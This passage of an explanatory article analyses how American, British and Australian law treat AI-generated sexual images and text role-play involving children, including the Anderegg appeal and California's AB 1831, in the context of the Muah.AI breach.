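Realistic images can also harm children indirectly, because police may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist while a real one waits for help. This concern applies to realistic images that circulate, but not to text role-play.

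### Prompts as private thoughts

Unlike a thought, a prompt goes to a company's server, which processes it and sends something back, often to a paying customer. Someone who asks for a picture is therefore more like a person commissioning an illustration than a person daydreaming. In June 2026, police in Pennsylvania arrested a man accused of making and sharing sexualised images of children with Grok, the chatbot linked to the social network X. He faces charges that include sexual abuse of children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County man accused of creating child porn using X’s AI chatbot* (2026). These are still allegations, but the police treated the person accused of giving the instructions as responsible for the images.

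The comparison with thought works much better for text. Typing a scene to a chatbot, for nobody else to read, is close to writing a diary, and many people keep diaries on a company's server. Unlike a diary, though, a companion chatbot replies, playing whatever part the user gives it, including a child's, for as long as the user likes. If no real child appears in the scene, any harm to children would have to come through its effect on the user, who might become more likely to abuse a child.

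### Evidence that use reinforces the desire

Child-protection organisations believe that this effect exists. Kerry Smith, chief executive of the IWF, says research shows that viewing CSAM can normalise the sexual abuse of children. In *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, a post for the same charity, Hardy (2025) says the same of AI-generated material and adds that it can escalate offending. Neither names the research. California's lawmakers cited a correlation between consuming CSAM and a greater risk of abusing a child in person.

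Such a correlation could exist even if the material had no effect, because people with a sexual interest in children may be more likely both to look for it and to offend. American judges who examined the research in 2026 called the results "inconclusive". Their opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), quotes a 2009 paper by Kevin Williams and colleagues on deviant fantasies and behaviour, which left open three explanations for the link: fantasies may encourage people to act, they may replay past acts, or something else, such as a strong sex drive, may cause both.

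The judges also cited the US Sentencing Commission, which reported in 2021 that 43.9% of child pornography possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct". That figure covers only people whom the authorities had caught, and those who escape notice may behave differently. The commission also counted conduct that came before or alongside the possession offence, so the figure can't show that looking at images led to that conduct.

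An earlier, 2012 report by the commission concluded that, according to most research at the time, viewing child pornography did not cause people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. It also cited research on offenders whom assessors had already judged unlikely to reoffend sexually. How often these offenders used pornography did not appear to predict new crimes. But these findings reveal little about people who do have other risk factors, and the people California's lawmakers described as moving from images to physical abuse were "some higher risk offenders".

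None of this research tested AI companions. A chatbot that responds to every message might reinforce a desire more strongly than a picture does, or it might give some people an outlet that keeps them away from children. Researchers can't ethically assign people to use one to find out which. A company can still refuse these requests as a precaution, but imprisoning someone for a private text on the ground that it will lead to abuse would need better evidence than these studies provide.

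### American law on images

American law treats sexual pictures of real children differently from pictures of invented ones. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't cover pictures made by sexually exploiting children. Making them harms a child, and each copy is a lasting record of the abuse. Prosecutors don't have to show that such pictures are legally obscene. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish people for possessing them even at home.

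Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography in 1996 to computer-generated images that appear to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that producing such images harms no child and that the government had shown only a remote connection to later abuse. The Court left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, which nobody had challenged, and noted that those pictures affect real children's interests. The ruling would therefore offer little protection to a Muah.AI user who obtained a sexual picture of an identifiable child.

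A picture of an invented child is a crime under federal law only if it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals as a whole, by community standards, to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which Congress passed in 2003, bans obscene pictures of minors, including drawings, whether or not the minor exists. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review a conviction for a hand-drawn cartoon on a man's computer.

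*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) offers the closest legal support for the defence Hunt encountered. Police had found obscene films in a man's home, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish him merely for having them there. Under the ruling, the government may not try to protect people's minds by controlling what they read or watch alone at home, but it does not give anyone a right to sell obscene material or send it to others.

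### The Anderegg case

The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, tested whether *Stanley* protects AI-generated images of children. According to the government, Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children. He then allegedly sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages to NCMEC in October 2023. The government concedes that the images do not show any actual child.

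Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and also with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge in February 2025 but kept the other three, and the government appealed that March, according to Newser's *Appeal Asks*.

On 25 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. The government argued that *Stanley* covered only pornography showing adults, but the judges held that its protection depended on where the material was. The government also argued that AI images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real abuse images and make real cases harder to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. It had left room for stronger evidence of a link to abuse, but the appeals judges found that the government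 had mostly repeated its earlier arguments.

The judges were uneasy about the result. Judge Lee, who wrote the ruling, added a separate opinion, joined by one of the other two judges, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. Lee cited research that found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. In *Osborne*, the Supreme Court allowed a ban on home possession in order to reduce demand for real abuse, and AI could add to that demand if developers need abuse images for training. The government had not raised this point, so Lee's court could not decide it.

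The other three charges remain, and no rehearing request or Supreme Court petition is publicly known. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. For now, the ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

*Stanley* would probably help Muah.AI's users less than it helped Anderegg, who made the images on his own machine. Muah.AI's users receive each picture over the internet, and the Supreme Court has refused to extend *Stanley* to importing obscene material or carrying it across state lines, even for private use. Prosecutors could therefore charge a user with receiving or producing an obscene image instead of possessing it.

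### Role-play and failed requests in the United States

Section 1466A and the federal child pornography laws cover only visual depictions, so they do not apply to written role-play. Older federal obscenity laws do cover words. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), another appeals court upheld a man's convictions for receiving obscene cartoons and for emails that described the sexual abuse of children. A prosecutor could try to apply the obscenity laws to a chatbot's replies, but would have to prove that the conversation as a whole was obscene. Even then, a user who only kept the text at home could rely on *Stanley*.

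An image request that produced nothing could still be a criminal attempt, because section 1466A also punishes attempts. The prosecutor would have to prove that the user wanted an obscene picture and took a substantial step towards getting one. A detailed prompt is good evidence of what the user wanted. The prosecutor could more easily argue that sending the prompt was a substantial step if the site normally produced such pictures than if it always blocked such requests.

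Federal law also bans soliciting child pornography, including obscene pictures of minors. The Supreme Court upheld that ban in *United States v. Williams* (2008), holding that the First Amendment doesn't protect offers or requests for illegal material. But the ban is aimed at people who trade with one another, so it doesn't clearly cover a request to software.

### Britain and Australia

British law on pictures is much simpler because it does not depend on whether the child exists. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and images that look like photographs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 extends the law to other prohibited images of children, such as drawings and cartoons. Neither act has an exception for material kept at home. Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency, which leads British policing of serious crime, said in the IWF's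 announcement that producing, possessing or sharing such material is an offence "regardless of whether it depicts a real child or not".

When IWF analysts first looked at the chatbot site they investigated in 2025, they saw mostly manga-style pictures and found nothing they could act on. A link on social media later took them to a version of the site with more realistic images, some of them illegal. Sixteen of their 17 reports mostly concerned nudity or sexual posing, which British guidelines treat as the least severe category. Fourteen featured children who appeared to be 11 to 13. The analysts did not generate any pictures, so their findings concern what the site already displayed.

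The analysts judged that nobody could mistake the prompts behind the images for innocent or accidental requests. They didn't need to identify a real child or show that the pictures were obscene under American law. An American prosecutor with the same files would have had to do one or the other, and obscenity could be hard to prove for pictures that show only nudity or posing.

In Britain, both Acts deal with images rather than text. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 covers writing, but it punishes publishing obscene material, or having it for gain, rather than private possession. It isn't clear that sending a chatbot a message no other person is meant to read counts as publishing it. The law covers a failed request for an illegal image more clearly, because a person who tries to commit a crime can be guilty of an attempt.

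Australia is stricter about text. The federal Criminal Code's definition of child abuse material includes written descriptions as well as pictures, and it covers people who only appear or are implied to be under 18. Using the internet to access, send or solicit such material is an offence even if no "actual" abuse took place. A sexual role-play about an invented child could therefore be a crime even without a picture. A request for an image could also be a crime, even if the system refused it, because the prompt may itself describe abuse.

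### The bill Hunt quoted and the newer laws

Hunt predicted in October 2024 that the law would catch up with people who generate CSAM, and quoted a sentence from a bill to extend existing offences to AI-generated material. Hunt did not name the bill. The sentence appears in California's Assembly Bill 1831, as CalMatters reproduces it, and in its companion, Senate Bill 1381, according to AGORA's *California SB 1381* (2024), so Hunt may have quoted either. Hunt wrote that the bill "can't pass soon enough", but the governor had signed both bills on 29 September, before 404 Media reported the hack. They took effect in January 2025.

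California's Assembly passed AB 1831 by 71 votes to none. ACLU California Action, a civil liberties group, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, according to the California Senate's analysis, *AB 1831*. The final law is narrower than the sentence Hunt quoted might suggest. It covers AI-generated pictures of people who only appear to be under 18 only if the pictures are obscene. The offences for depicting minors apply only to visual works, so most of the role-play in the Muah.AI data would fall outside them, although California's general ban on distributing obscene material also covers writing.

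The California law also punishes people for possessing obscene AI-generated pictures of apparent minors, even at home, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Anderegg*. California's courts don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but a defendant there could make the same argument from *Stanley*.

Arizona changed its law in September 2025 to punish AI-generated child abuse images as severely as real ones. *Arizona indicts man for using AI to create child sex abuse images* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2026) reported that prosecutors in Phoenix announced the first indictment under the change in May 2026. They accused a man of possessing abuse material that included two images in which AI had put a real child's face on another young person's body. The police had acted on a tip from NCMEC.

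The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI forgeries. James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under it after pleading guilty in April 2026, according to the Justice Department. Strahler also admitted to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and received 15 years in prison, WHIO reported. The offence under that Act concerned forged images of real people. The charge over obscene images of children did not depend on it, because section 1466A had covered such images since 2003.

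No prosecution is publicly known to have come from the Muah.AI data.
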